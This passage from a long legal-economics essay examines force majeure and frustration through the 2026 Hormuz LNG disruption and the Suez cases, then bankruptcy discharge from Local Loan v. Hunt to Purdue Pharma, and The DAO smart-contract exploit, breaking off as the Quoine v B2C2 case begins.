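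Causation matters most when prices jump. The Asian spot price of LNG rose by nearly a third in a day after the March strikes. A seller with one cargo left might tell its regular customer that the war had prevented delivery, then sell the gas to someone else for more. If the seller could have delivered to its customer, its own choice, rather than the war, caused the failure. WilmerHale's *Paper Versus Physical* (2026) raises the same problem for oil.

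The seller must then give notice, often within a fixed time, so that the buyer can look for other supplies. QatarEnergy renewed its notices monthly, and by November they ran to the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Orlen Moves to End QatarEnergy LNG Contract After Delivery Failures* (2026). DLA Piper advised companies not to withdraw a notice too soon after a ceasefire, because they might be in a weaker position if fighting resumed and they had to declare force majeure again. This advice is sensible for a seller, but it may leave notices in place after deliveries become possible.

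Many force majeure clauses also require the party relying on them to make reasonable efforts to overcome the problem. In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), the UK Supreme Court limited this duty. MUR had agreed to carry bauxite for RTI for payment in US dollars, but American sanctions on RTI's parent company made dollar payments difficult. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any extra cost. The court held that MUR could refuse and still rely on its force majeure clause, because reasonable efforts did not include accepting something other than what the contract required.

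The same reasoning could matter for Qatari gas. QatarEnergy has agreed to buy large amounts of American LNG, which would serve Italian customers just as well. But al-Kaabi said that the company's long-term contracts run "point-to-point", from a named export terminal to a named destination. If so, probably neither Edison nor QatarEnergy could insist on substituting an American cargo.

If the clause applies, it usually suspends the contract instead of ending it. During the suspension, the buyer gets no gas and can't claim damages for the missed deliveries. The two sides may later add the missed cargoes to the delivery schedule or extend the contract. According to S&P Global's *Hormuz reopening unlikely to quickly unwind LNG supply backlog* (2026), most LNG contracts put each year's normal deliveries ahead of missed ones, so a buyer could wait well into 2027 or beyond for the missed cargoes.

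A long suspension may give one or both sides a right to terminate. According to Warsaw Business Journal's *Orlen terminates major Qatari LNG contract* (2026), the contract that Orlen ended covered a million tonnes a year until 2034, was worth about €570 million in 2026, and stays in force for 60 days after the notice. Orlen kept a second Qatari contract for up to the same amount of LNG. The cancelled contract was linked to oil prices, while the other is linked to gas prices. Orlen may therefore have used the interruption partly to drop the less attractive deal, although the contracts may also have had different termination clauses.

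No judgment or award on QatarEnergy's notices appears to be public. Many LNG contracts send disputes to confidential arbitration, so other companies may never learn the outcome. A Hormuz dispute reached closing arguments at the High Court in London in November, but Law360's *Baltic Says Mercuria's Hormuz Claim Masks Trading Mistakes* shows that it concerned the reliability of a published freight benchmark, not an excuse for failing to perform.

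### When the contract has no clause

English courts once gave no relief when circumstances changed. In *Paradine v Jane* (1647), a landlord sued for about three years' rent. The tenant replied that Prince Rupert's army had driven him off the land during the English Civil War, so he had earned nothing from it. The judges made him pay because a person who takes on a duty by contract must perform it whatever happens, "because he might have provided against it by his contract". They added that a tenant who would have kept any unexpected profits should also bear unexpected losses.

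*Taylor v Caldwell* (1863) created an exception. Taylor had agreed to pay £100 a day to use the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall in London for concerts and fêtes on four days in the summer of 1861. The hall burnt down less than a week before the first concert, through no fault of either side. Taylor sued for the money he had wasted on advertising and preparations, but Mr Justice Blackburn rejected the claim. He reasoned that both sides had assumed the hall would exist, so the contract contained an unstated condition that its destruction would excuse them. Judges already treated some personal contracts this way. For example, nobody could sue a dead author's estate for failing to finish a book.

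Forty years later, in *Krell v Henry* (1903), the Court of Appeal applied the idea to a contract that both sides could still perform. Henry had agreed to pay £75 for the daytime use of rooms in Pall Mall on 26 and 27 June 1902, when Edward VII's coronation processions were due to pass. The king fell ill, and the organisers postponed the processions. Henry had paid £25 and refused to pay the rest. The court held that he owed nothing more because the procession was the foundation of the contract.

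The same court limited this excuse that summer. Hutton had hired a steamboat to take passengers to watch the king review the fleet at Spithead and to cruise around the ships. The review was cancelled, but the ships were still there, and the court held him to the contract. Because the cruise was still possible, he bore the risk that fewer people would pay for it.

Judges now ask whether the event has made performance radically different from what the parties agreed, instead of relying on an unstated condition as they once did. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham* (1956), a builder had promised 78 houses in eight months but needed 22 months because of a labour shortage. The House of Lords refused to release it from the fixed price, because the work had become slower and more expensive but was still the work it had promised.

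Frustration also fits a partial loss like QatarEnergy's poorly, since 12 production units are intact. In a 1990 English case, a company had promised to move a drilling rig on one of its two special barges. One barge sank, and the company used the other for different customers. The Court of Appeal held that the contract was not frustrated, because the company had chosen which contracts to perform. The contract's force majeure clause could still have excused the company if the sinking was not its fault. American law deals with partial losses more directly. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller who can meet only part of its commitments because of such an event must divide its supplies fairly among its customers.

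When frustration applies, it ends the whole contract automatically, even if both sides would prefer to wait or agree a new price. A 1943 statute lets a court order the return of money already paid and make some allowance for expenses. An interruption of a year or two in a 25-year gas contract is unlikely to meet the test, and DLA Piper thought the ceasefire had made frustration even harder to argue because the disruption now looked temporary.

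### The Suez cases

The closest precedents for Hormuz come from the closure of the Suez Canal in November 1956, after Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt. Ships could still go around Africa, so courts had to decide whether a longer and more expensive voyage excused a party from performing the contract.

In *Tsakiroglou v Noblee Thorl*, which the House of Lords decided in 1961, a seller had agreed in October 1956 to ship 300 tons of Sudanese groundnuts to Hamburg for £50 a ton, including freight. The closure of the Suez Canal then lengthened the voyage from about 4,400 miles to 11,100 and raised freight from £7.50 a ton to £15. The seller shipped nothing. The Lords held that it was in breach because the groundnuts would survive the longer voyage, the contract set no delivery date in Hamburg, and the extra cost was 15% of the price. The contract's force majeure clause did not excuse the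 seller, since it covered events that prevented shipment and the seller could have loaded the nuts at Port Sudan. The Lords also overruled an English judge's earlier decision to release a seller in a similar case.

American courts reached much the same result under a more flexible test called impracticability, which can excuse performance that is possible but extremely burdensome. In *Transatlantic Financing v United States* (1966), a ship was carrying American wheat from Texas to Iran when the canal closed. The ship went around Africa, about 3,000 miles further, and its owner claimed the extra cost from the government. Judge Skelly Wright asked whether something unexpected had happened, whether the contract or trade custom had put the risk on either side, and whether the event had made the voyage commercially impracticable. He held that it had not, because the ship and crew were fit for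 the longer route and the detour added $43,972, or about 14%, to a freight price of $305,843. He also thought the shipowner was at least as well placed as the government to work out the cost of an alternative route and insure against it.

LNG ships have no other route out of the Gulf, so QatarEnergy has a much stronger case than the sellers had in 1956. But once some tankers were getting through, the excuse depended increasingly on danger and cost. Maritime Logistics Professional reports that war-risk insurance rose from about 0.25% of a ship's value to as much as 5%, adding $2.5 million to $12.5 million to the cost of a modern tanker's voyage. At the price in Orlen's cancelled contract, a typical cargo of 75,000 tonnes is worth roughly $50 million, so the extra insurance equals 5% to 25% of the cargo's value. Under the Suez cases, a seller who has to deliver the gas to the buyer's port could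 probably not rely on the insurance cost alone. The seller would have a stronger argument if it could show that the voyage was too dangerous or that the damaged plant could not fill the ship.

### Letting a judge change the contract

Courts in France and Germany can adjust a contract when circumstances change. French civil courts long refused to do this. In 1876 France's highest civil court would not let judges raise a charge for irrigation water that the parties' predecessors had fixed in the sixteenth century. Since October 2016, article 1195 of the Civil Code has allowed judges to adjust contracts. A party can ask to renegotiate if an unforeseeable change has made performance excessively expensive and it had not accepted that risk. It must keep performing during the talks. If the talks fail, the parties can jointly ask a judge to adapt the contract. If they do not agree on that within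 a reasonable time, either one can ask the judge to revise or end it.

German judges developed a similar power during the hyperinflation of the 1920s, when borrowers could repay mortgages in worthless currency. It is now section 313 of the Civil Code. A party can demand an adjustment if the basis of the contract has changed so seriously that it would be unreasonable to hold that party to the old terms, given how the contract and the law allocate the risk. If no reasonable adjustment is possible, the party can withdraw. In 2022 Germany's highest civil court ruled that a clothing shop forced to close for a month during the Covid pandemic might deserve a rent reduction. But it overturned a lower court's decision simply to halve the rent, because judges had to consider each tenant's losses and any state aid the tenant had received.

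Suppose the cost of building the machine in the earlier example rises from 80 to 130 after the parties agree on a price of 100. An English court would leave the price unchanged, and the seller would lose 30 by delivering. If a French judge found the increase excessive and unforeseeable, the judge might split it equally between the parties and set the price at 125. The seller would then lose 5, and the buyer's gain would fall from 50 to 25.

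This keeps the contract in force without requiring the buyer to agree, and it relieves a seller who could not have foreseen the change. But the buyer may have chosen a fixed price to avoid paying for a rise in the seller's costs. If judges divide every large increase between the parties, a fixed price protects the buyer only against small ones. French parties can exclude article 1195, and companies that want certainty often do.

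American judges rarely revise contract prices. One did so in 1980, when a company processing aluminium under a long-term contract faced a loss of more than $60 million because its electricity costs had risen far faster than the contract's price index. The companies settled during the appeal, and few courts have followed the decision.

### Who could insure the risk more cheaply?

Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield proposed an economic test for these cases in 1977. They argued that a court should ask which party could have prevented the event more cheaply or, if neither could reasonably have prevented it, which could have insured against it more cheaply. Insurance here includes any arrangement that spreads or reduces a loss, such as keeping a second supplier. The court should excuse the seller if the buyer was better placed to bear the risk, but treat the failure to deliver as a breach if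 the seller was.

Suppose the machine seller's workshop has a 2% chance of burning down, and a war has a 2% chance of closing the only route to the buyer. Either event would cost the buyer 50, so each risk carries an average loss of 1 per contract. Both companies dislike large losses enough to pay more than that for protection. The seller can prevent the fire by spending 0.4 on sprinklers, but neither side can prevent the war. The buyer can protect itself against the war more cheaply than the seller can, because it knows how much it would lose and whom else it could buy from.

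| Cost of protection | If the seller bears the risk | If the buyer bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in the seller's workshop | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| War that closes the only route | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Under Posner and Rosenfield's test, a court would excuse the seller after a war but not after a fire. The buyer would insure against the war and the seller would install sprinklers, at a total cost of 1.5. The total would be 2.0 if courts never excused the seller and 2.4 if they excused the seller in both cases.

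But courts rarely know these figures. Suppose a court assigns each risk to the right party only half the time. Even if the parties can predict its mistakes, the average cost is 2.2, which is worse than never excusing anyone. In this example, a court has to be right nearly two times in three to improve on the strict rule of 1647. If the parties can't predict what the court will do, both may also pay for protection against the same risk. The economist and lawyer Alan Sykes argued in 1990 that an excuse improves on ordinary damages only under conditions that courts would find hard to identify.

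The test can support either side in the Hormuz disruption. QatarEnergy could not have stopped the missiles, and each buyer knew best how much gas it needed and where else to get it. Orlen said its own production and other contracts covered its needs, which suggests buyers were better placed to insure. But QatarEnergy could have bought gas outside the Gulf for all its customers at once, perhaps more cheaply than dozens of them could separately. To apply the test properly, an arbitrator would need to know what those supplies would have cost each side years before the war.

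### Why a narrow excuse may protect commitment

Every excuse makes a promise less reliable, but some do so much less than others. Suppose that out of a hundred contracts for machines, delivery becomes impossible in two, and the seller's costs rise by more than half in another ten. If the law excuses only impossibility, the buyer gets neither a machine nor damages in two cases. If it also excuses sharp cost increases, that number rises to as many as twelve. In the extra ten, other sellers' prices have often risen too, which is when the buyer most needs the agreed price.

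No court order could have produced a machine in the first two cases, so the buyer gives up only compensation. Outsiders can also check more easily whether a strait is closed than whether a seller's costs have risen. A broad excuse would give sellers a reason to exaggerate their costs and more leverage to pressure buyers into paying a higher price.

Companies that want more flexibility than a narrow rule offers can write it into the contract and adjust the price. This is easiest for energy companies with specialist lawyers. A small business may sign a standard form without thinking about war or disease, and one disaster could ruin it, as the rent might have ruined the tenant in *Paradine v Jane*. Such businesses benefit more from a French or German judge's power to divide a loss between the parties, and they are less likely to have relied on the precise terms.

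LNG companies may narrow the excuses in their contracts after the war. Patricia Tiller, a lawyer in Dubai, told S&P Global that new contracts could exclude a closure of Hormuz from force majeure because it is now a known risk. A seller who accepted this would have to deliver from elsewhere or pay damages, and would presumably charge more. QatarEnergy's agreements for up to seven million tonnes of American LNG a year could eventually support such a promise, but only if its contracts stop tying each delivery to one terminal.

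## Local Loan v. Hunt: release from debt through bankruptcy

Under contract law, running out of money does not excuse a borrower from paying, even when the cause is illness or a lost job. The doctrines that may excuse a seller when a strait closes do not apply. Relief comes from bankruptcy law, which can end the debt.

On 17 September 1930 an Illinois wage earner named Hunt borrowed $300 from the Local Loan Company and signed over part of his future wages as security. He filed for bankruptcy less than six months later, and in October 1932 a federal court discharged him from his past debts. Eight days after that, Local Loan sued Hunt's employer for a share of the wages Hunt had earned since going bankrupt.

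Illinois law favoured the lender because the state's highest court had held that an assignment of future wages creates a lien, a right over particular property that can outlast the owner's bankruptcy. Hunt could have fought the claim in Chicago, but he would have had to appeal through several courts over a small loan, and he might have lost his job because of the dispute. He went back to the bankruptcy court instead, and it ordered Local Loan to stop pursuing the claim. The lender appealed and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Local Loan Co. v. Hunt* (1934).

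Justice George Sutherland first argued that the power to earn is not property until it has produced earnings, and that by the time Hunt earned these wages he no longer owed the debt they were supposed to secure. Local Loan's lawyers countered that some states let farmers mortgage crops they have not yet planted.

Sutherland's better argument was that bankruptcy exists to give an honest but unfortunate debtor a new start. He thought the power to earn a living was at least as much a personal liberty as a property right, and that a worker whose whole pay goes to a creditor is hardly better off than one with no pay. Hunt had pledged only part of his pay for a small loan, but the same rule would have applied to someone who had pledged nearly all of it. Hunt did not face prison for leaving his job, as Alonzo Bailey had in Alabama, but he would still have been working partly for his lender if the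 claim on his wages had survived his bankruptcy.

### How people get a discharge today

Most individuals who go bankrupt in the United States use Chapter 7 or Chapter 13 of the Bankruptcy Code. Under Chapter 7, a trustee sells the debtor's property, except for certain protected items, and divides the money among the creditors. The court then cancels most of the remaining debts, usually within a few months, and the debtor keeps all later wages. Creditors tend to get very little because most debtors have almost nothing to sell. *Debt Relief and Debtor Outcomes* (Dobbie and Song, 2015) cites an average repayment of about 1%.

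Under Chapter 13, debtors keep their property but make payments out of their income for three to five years, and the court cancels the remaining debt when they finish. The plan can include missed mortgage payments, so Chapter 13 appeals to people who are about to lose their homes. It is also much harder to complete than Chapter 7. In Dobbie and Song's data, which end before a major reform in 2005, 98.4% of Chapter 7 cases ended in a discharge, compared with 48.8% of Chapter 13 cases. Since the reform, people who earn more than the median in their state have had to pass a means test to use Chapter 7.

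Neither chapter takes away a lender's rights over a house or car that secures a loan. The debtor can escape the debt only by giving up the property or paying for it. People can therefore still make a fairly binding promise to repay by pledging something they own. Hunt had only his future work to pledge, so his lender did not have this protection.

Germany had no consumer bankruptcy until 1999. A German debtor now usually waits three years for a discharge, down from what was normally six before a recent reform. During that time the debtor must work or look for work and hand over any income above a protected minimum. German law was also more favorable to lenders like Local Loan. Until 2014, a lender with an assignment of wages could keep collecting for two years after the bankruptcy began. The German procedure is much slower than Chapter 7 but quicker than a five-year plan under Chapter 13.

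### What discharge does to the price of a loan

Suppose a lender makes 100 one-year loans of 1,000 each, and needs 105,000 back to cover its own costs. Four of the borrowers will lose their jobs and be unable to pay on time. If there is no discharge, the lender eventually collects half of what those four owe by taking part of their wages. The break-even interest rate, *r*, then satisfies

(96 + 4 × 0.5) × 1,000 × (1 + *r*) = 105,000

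which gives a rate of 7.1%. If the four can get a discharge and pay nothing, the lender has to recover everything from the other 96, and the rate rises to 9.4%.

| | No discharge | Discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even interest rate | 7.1% | 9.4% |
| Each of the 96 repays | 1,071 | 1,094 |
| Each of the 4 repays | 536 | 0 |

Discharge works here like insurance. Each of the 96 pays about 22 extra, which together exactly covers the 536 that each of the four no longer has to pay. Since nobody knows in advance who will lose a job, a cautious borrower might well want this insurance.

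Like other insurance, it can change how people behave. Regulation's *Abuse or Protection* (2006) points out that debtors may work less when losing a job or a business has milder consequences, and that credit becomes harder to get and more expensive. If discharge leads two more of the hundred borrowers to default and pay nothing, the interest rate rises to 11.7%. Some people will then get no loan, and a few may turn to lenders like Perez, who collected through threats instead of the courts.

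The calculation also assumes that the lender can collect something from the four by taking part of their wages. If they stop working because so much of their pay goes to the lender, the lender may collect nothing. The break-even rate would then be 9.4% even without discharge, and refusing to release the four from their debts would benefit nobody.

### Why a borrower cannot sign it away

American courts will not let a borrower give up the right to a discharge in return for a lower interest rate. *Waiving (some Of) Your Bankruptcy Rights Before You File* recounts that a New York federal court rejected such a clause in 1933, reasoning that if these clauses were enforceable, lenders would routinely include them and the Bankruptcy Act would become useless. Alexi's *What is the current state of the law on prepetition waivers* cites a 1966 ruling in which a federal appeals court also described advance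 waivers as void.

The court's prediction in 1933 was plausible even for a competitive market. If lenders offered 7.1% with a waiver and 9.4% without one, the borrowers most confident of repaying would sign first. Lenders would notice that the rest defaulted more often and charge them more, which would push the next safest group into signing. Lenders would soon treat a refusal to sign as evidence that a borrower was likely to default.

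This explains how the right could disappear, but not why the law should stop people from giving it up. Thomas Jackson, an American law professor, gave the best-known answer in *The Fresh-Start Policy in Bankruptcy Law* (1985). He argued first that many people borrow impulsively to buy things now, even though they know they will regret it later, and that they might welcome a rule that protects them from themselves. Discharge does this indirectly, because a lender that cannot rely on taking a borrower's wages for the next twenty years has a reason to ask whether the borrower can afford the loan.

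Jackson also thought that people underestimate the risks of borrowing, even when they consider them calmly. In the example, a waiver saves a borrower 22 if all goes well and costs 536 if it does not. At the true risk of 4%, the waiver is worth nothing on average, but a borrower who puts the risk at 1% will think it is worth about 17 and sign it.

His remaining reason was that other people bear some of the loss when a debtor is ruined. *Abuse or Protection* gives as examples families who lose their homes, children who leave school to work, and debtors who need public assistance. A borrower and a lender who agree on a waiver have no reason to take all of this loss into account. Jackson argued that public assistance encourages careless borrowing, since the state will support a debtor who is ruined. Discharge moves more of the loss to the lender, which is well placed to monitor how much its customers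 borrow.

The argument about impulsiveness is the weakest of these, because discharge also makes reckless borrowing less painful, so it restrains impulsive people only if lenders become more careful. Underestimated risk is a better reason, although it would also support letting people waive discharge after getting proper advice. The harm to families and taxpayers is harder to answer, because advising the borrower doesn't remove it. How much weight it deserves depends on what happens to people who ask for a discharge and don't get one.

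### Lenient and strict judges

People who go bankrupt differ from people who do not, so comparing the two groups is a poor way to measure the effect of debt relief. Dobbie and Song avoided this problem by looking at how courts assign cases. Many American bankruptcy courts assign Chapter 13 cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges dismiss more of them than others, so two similar debtors can get different results by chance.

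Comparing two judges shows how the method works. One is moderately strict by the study's standards and protects about 42 of every 100 debtors, while the other is moderately lenient and protects about 48. If the lenient judge's debtors later earn an average of $334 a year more, and the only relevant difference is that six more in every 100 received protection, those six must account for the whole gain, or about $5,570 a year each.

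Dobbie and Song applied this method to about 490,000 people who filed between 1992 and 2005, using tax and death records. They estimated that protection raised annual earnings by $5,562 over the next five years, or about 25% of what filers had earned before. It reduced the chance of dying within five years by 1.2 percentage points and the chance of losing a home to foreclosure by 19.1 points.

Most of the difference arose because the earnings of people whom judges turned away fell sharply and stayed low, while those who received protection earned about as much as before. One likely reason is wage garnishment. With the minimum wage at $7.25 an hour, federal law protects the first $217.50 of a worker's weekly take-home pay from ordinary creditors. They can take everything between that and $290, and if the worker takes home more than $290, they can take a quarter of the total. A worker whose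 take-home pay rises from $217.50 to $290 may therefore keep none of the increase, which is very close to what Sutherland described. Dobbie and Song found larger effects on earnings where state law let creditors take more. Protected debtors were also much more likely to stay in the same job and the same state, perhaps because they had no creditors to avoid.

These are large effects, but they apply to people whose cases were close enough for the choice of judge to matter. The estimated fall in foreclosures is bigger than the foreclosure rate among dismissed filers, so either these people were in unusual danger of losing their homes or the estimate is too high. Besides cancelling debts, Chapter 13 gives people time to catch up on a mortgage. For Chapter 7, which most debtors use, Dobbie and Song had to rely on a weaker comparison over time. It suggested an earnings gain of less than $2,000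 a year, a small fall in foreclosures and no change in deaths.

Hamdi, Kalda and Wu's *Intergenerational Effects of Debt Relief* (2024) used the same differences between judges to study about 307,000 children whose parents had filed under Chapter 13. Fifteen years later, the children of protected parents earned $1,755 a year more, or 5.6% of the average, were 4.2 percentage points more likely to own a home, and were more likely to have gone to college. The study covers only children who had borrowed money while using their parents' address and whose later employers shared payroll data, so it may miss some of the poorest. Its estimate that the children's income is 35.5% higher by age 40 is less reliable, because only those born by 1982 had reached that age.

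This is some of the best evidence for Jackson's point about costs to others, since the children had no say in what their parents signed. But both studies compare people who had already borrowed, so they cannot show how much the prospect of a discharge adds to the price of credit or whether it leads people to borrow more.

### The rush of October 2005

A change in the law let researchers study the price. In April 2005 President George W. Bush signed the Bankruptcy Abuse Prevention and Consumer Protection Act, which introduced the means test, lengthened the minimum wait between discharges, and added paperwork and compulsory courses. The average cost of a Chapter 7 case rose from $868 to $1,309.

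The new rules took effect on 17 October. More than 400,000 households filed in the week before, about 13 times the usual number. Gross, Kluender and colleagues (2021), in *The Economic Consequences of Bankruptcy Reform*, found that filings then fell by roughly half. Even after allowing for the rush, there were about a million fewer bankruptcies by the end of 2007 than expected from earlier trends.

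Supporters of the reform, including Richard Posner, expected it to lower interest rates. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, predicted that lenders would keep the savings. To find out, Gross and colleagues compared credit card offers sent to people with different credit scores. People with good scores had rarely gone bankrupt, so the reform hardly changed the risk of lending to them. Among people with poor scores, the chance of filing within a year fell by an average of 1.75 percentage points. If the reform made loans cheaper, these borrowers should have seen the biggest fall in rates.

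For each percentage point by which the risk of bankruptcy fell, lenders cut the interest rate they offered by 0.7 to 0.9 points. The researchers would have expected a cut of 0.8 to 1.13 points in a perfectly competitive market, so lenders seem to have passed on most of their savings. Rates began to fall soon after Bush signed the Act, when lenders could first count on the change. Lending to people with poor credit was also expanding in these years for other reasons, but the result held when the researchers allowed for separate trends in that market and when they left out 2007.

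Each borrower saved a modest amount. Someone with a poor credit score who owed $1,000 would have paid about $13 to $16 less a year. But Gross and colleagues also found that fewer uninsured patients in California went bankrupt because of an unexpected hospital stay. Before the reform, such a stay led about 1.5% of them to file for bankruptcy within two years. Afterwards the figure was 0.4%, although patients' unpaid bills were about as large.

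Congress wanted to stop people with good incomes from abusing the system, but the average income of those who filed did not fall. The higher fees and extra paperwork seem to have kept out people of all incomes. Posner was largely right about interest rates, and Warren was right that the law would also hurt people who had just been unlucky. The study does not show whether the lower rates were worth the lost insurance, but a reform aimed more precisely at abuse might have kept more of that insurance for a similar saving.

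### Debts that survive

*Discharge Discrimination* counts 21 types of debt that American bankruptcy law excludes from discharge, either outright or by presumption. Some exceptions depend on how the debt arose. A person who got a loan by fraud still owes it, which fits Sutherland's concern for the honest debtor and stops people from borrowing by fraud with a plan to discharge the debt later. Other exceptions depend on who would bear the loss. A parent cannot cancel child support through bankruptcy, because the child did not choose to lend the parent money and may have no other source of income. Many tax debts also survive, because other taxpayers would have to make up the difference.

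Student loans are harder to fit into this pattern. A court will cancel one only if repayment would cause undue hardship, a test that has been difficult to meet. Most students have done nothing dishonest, and many are young and optimistic about what they will earn, so Jackson's argument about underestimated risk applies to them particularly well. The usual defence of this rule is that a new graduate has few possessions and good prospects, and could otherwise cancel the loan just before starting a well-paid career. A lender cannot repossess an education as it can a car. But Local Loan was in roughly the same position, with no security except Hunt's future earnings, so the law lets students make much the same pledge that it refused to enforce against him.

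### Release for people who are not bankrupt

Companies usually reorganise under Chapter 11, which lets a court approve a plan that binds even creditors who voted against it. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, filed under this chapter in 2019 because of thousands of lawsuits over its part in the opioid epidemic. The Sackler family, which owned Purdue, had withdrawn $11 billion from the company between 2008 and 2016, according to Katten's *U.S. Supreme Court Removes Nonconsensual Releases From the Bankruptcy Plan Quiver*. None of the family filed for bankruptcy.

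The Sacklers offered to contribute more than $6 billion to the plan, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Purdue Pharma Supreme Court Rejects Nonconsensual Third-Party Releases*. In return, nobody could sue them over opioids again, including victims who had not consented. The Supreme Court rejected the plan by five votes to four in June 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) summarises the opinions. Justice Neil Gorsuch described bankruptcy as a "simple bargain" in which debtors get a discharge by making virtually all their assets available to creditors. The Sacklers wanted the benefit of a discharge without doing this, and the Court found nothing in the Code that generally allowed it. Congress had authorised such releases only in asbestos cases.

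Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, was more concerned with what the victims would receive. If everyone could sue the Sacklers separately, the first few to win might take all the money. The family could also demand that Purdue cover its legal costs, which would leave less for everyone else. He saw no good reason to believe the victims would recover anything without the releases.

Gorsuch's view fits better with the reasons for having a discharge. A bank can charge more interest because some of its customers will go bankrupt, but someone injured by a drug never agreed to lend anything and could not charge for the risk. The Sacklers also did not need protection from poverty. Kavanaugh's worry about a race to sue was reasonable, but the Court still allowed the family to buy releases from people who agreed.

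The family did return to the negotiations, and later accounted for most of a new $7.4 billion settlement. That suggests Kavanaugh was too pessimistic, although the victims had to wait longer. Colliander (2026), in *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*, reports that in October a bankruptcy judge refused to halt the sale of a mansion in Greenwich, Connecticut, belonging to Purdue's former head Richard Sackler and his wife. The proceeds will go towards the settlement, and the judge did not rule out evicting the couple.

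## The DAO and Quoine v B2C2: automated deals that went wrong

A bankruptcy court can release a debtor because the lender still has to collect the money. A smart contract is a program that can hold the money in advance and pay the lender before anyone reaches a court.

Nick Szabo, an American computer scientist, developed the idea of smart contracts in the 1990s. In *Smart Contracts*, he defined a smart contract as "a set of promises, specified in digital form", together with procedures for carrying them out. He wanted to build contract terms into hardware and software so that breaking them would be expensive, sometimes prohibitively so. His simplest example was a vending machine, which releases a drink only after the customer has paid. He also imagined a car bought on credit, with a lock that would shut out the owner and admit the bank if the owner missed payments. Szabo thought such a system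 should allow for hardship and should not switch off a car on the motorway.

Most smart contracts run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain under the same rules. People control their accounts with secret keys, but a program can have an account too. Anyone can send money to the program, and the money leaves only under the conditions in the program's code.

Suppose the buyer in the machine example puts the price of 100 into such a program. The program sends the money to the seller if the carrier reports delivery by 1 June, and otherwise returns it to the buyer. Neither side can change this alone, because the other computers on the network would reject any payment that broke the rules. The seller no longer has to worry that the buyer will take the machine and refuse to pay. But the program depends on the carrier's report, and it will pay the full price even if the machine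 arrives broken.

The economist Joshua Gans argues that smart contracts could reduce hold-ups by relying on facts that are easy to verify. Max Raskin's *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) compares them to older kinds of self-help, such as a landlord changing the locks to keep out squatters. The paper notes that automation ensures performance "for better or worse" by removing human discretion.

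### The DAO's missing ether

The DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation, was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Investors bought tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and could vote on which projects to fund. From 30 April to 28 May 2016 the fund raised about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million, according to Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws*.

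The terms on The DAO's website gave its code priority over any description in ordinary language. Such descriptions were "merely offered for educational purposes" and could not add to or change the code, so people had to read it to know what they had agreed to.

The program had an escape valve of its own. Members who disagreed with the majority could split off and take their share of the ether into a new fund, called a child DAO. In simplified form, the split worked like this:

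```
split(member):
    move the member's share of the ether to a child DAO
    pay the member any reward owed
    set the member's balance to 0
```

The steps were in the wrong order. A member's account could belong to a program, which ran when the account received the payment in the second step. On 17 June 2016 someone used a program that reacted to the payment by starting another split. The DAO had not yet reached its third step, so its records still showed the member's full balance and it moved the same share again. A member with a share of 100 who started the split 30 times would move 3,000. The DAO's programmers could have prevented this by setting the balance to zero first.

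While the attack was still going on, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the attacker was collecting ether many times over in a single transaction. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund. DAO Wiki's *How-To withdraw funds from the withdrawal contract* values the ether taken at about $50 million.

The next day somebody claiming to be the attacker published an open letter arguing that taking the ether was not theft, because the code allowed it and the terms made the code the contract. Nobody confirmed who wrote it, but the argument follows from a literal reading of the terms. Although no court ever ruled on the question, one would probably have rejected the argument, because no reasonable investor would have thought that members could withdraw each other's money.

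### A release that nobody had coded

The DAO's rules kept the ether in the attacker's child DAO for at least 27 days while the new fund was being set up. This delay gave everyone else a chance to react, though the designers had not intended it as time to settle a dispute.

No authority could simply return the money. A group of volunteers known as Robin Hood used the same flaw to move much of the remaining ether into funds they controlled, and also tried to recover what the attacker had taken. Fortune (2016) described their effort as partially successful. Ethereum's developers planned to freeze the attacker's ether but dropped the plan in late June after researchers found that it would expose the network to another kind of attack.

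The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that takes effect only for people who install the new software. The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports the network, did not think it could decide this alone. In *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Foundation's blog, Jeffrey Wilcke (2016) wrote that "no decision is the right one" and left the choice to the community. In an online vote weighted by how much ether each person held, 87% of the vote favoured the fork, but the voters held only about 5.5% of all ether.

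According to Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), the fork took place on 20 July 2016, and roughly 85% of miners, the operators whose computers added new entries to the ledger, adopted it. The old transactions stayed in the ledger, so the fork was not a full rollback, as Fortune had called it. The new software moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and volunteers' funds to a recovery contract, without needing permission from whoever controlled those funds. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork* specifies this as a transfer from a list of accounts. Investors could then exchange every 100 tokens for one ether. There were about 1.15 billion tokens, so this came to 11.5 million ether. Investors who had paid a higher price could claim the difference separately.

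A court that cancelled the split for mistake or fraud might also have ordered the attacker to return the money, but it would have heard both sides and given reasons that applied to later cases. The DAO had held roughly 15% of all ether, so many of the people deciding on the fork stood to get their own money back. The fork gave investors a fair result, but Ethereum's users had to invent the procedure after the loss because neither The DAO's code nor Ethereum's rules provided one.

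A minority kept running the old software. Their version of the ledger, on which the attacker kept the ether, became a separate currency called Ethereum Classic. In their declaration of independence, they promised a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, committed the Foundation to the new version but did not object to others continuing the old one. Anyone who had owned ordinary ether before the fork had the same amount on both ledgers afterwards.

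The minority raised the serious objection that if most users could agree to move one person's money, nobody could be sure they would not do it again. Ethereum's users have since been reluctant to repeat it. In November 2017 someone accidentally disabled code that many digital wallets shared, which froze more than 500,000 ether. The following year, voters rejected a change to the rules that would have recovered it. This made Ethereum's commitment to its ledger more believable, but the owners of the frozen ether were no more at fault than The DAO's investors. This kind of release depends on how many voters have lost money, so it is of little use to a small group of victims.

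### Trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market maker, a trader that continually offers to buy and sell so that others can trade when they want to. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) explains how one oversight led to 13 extraordinary trades.

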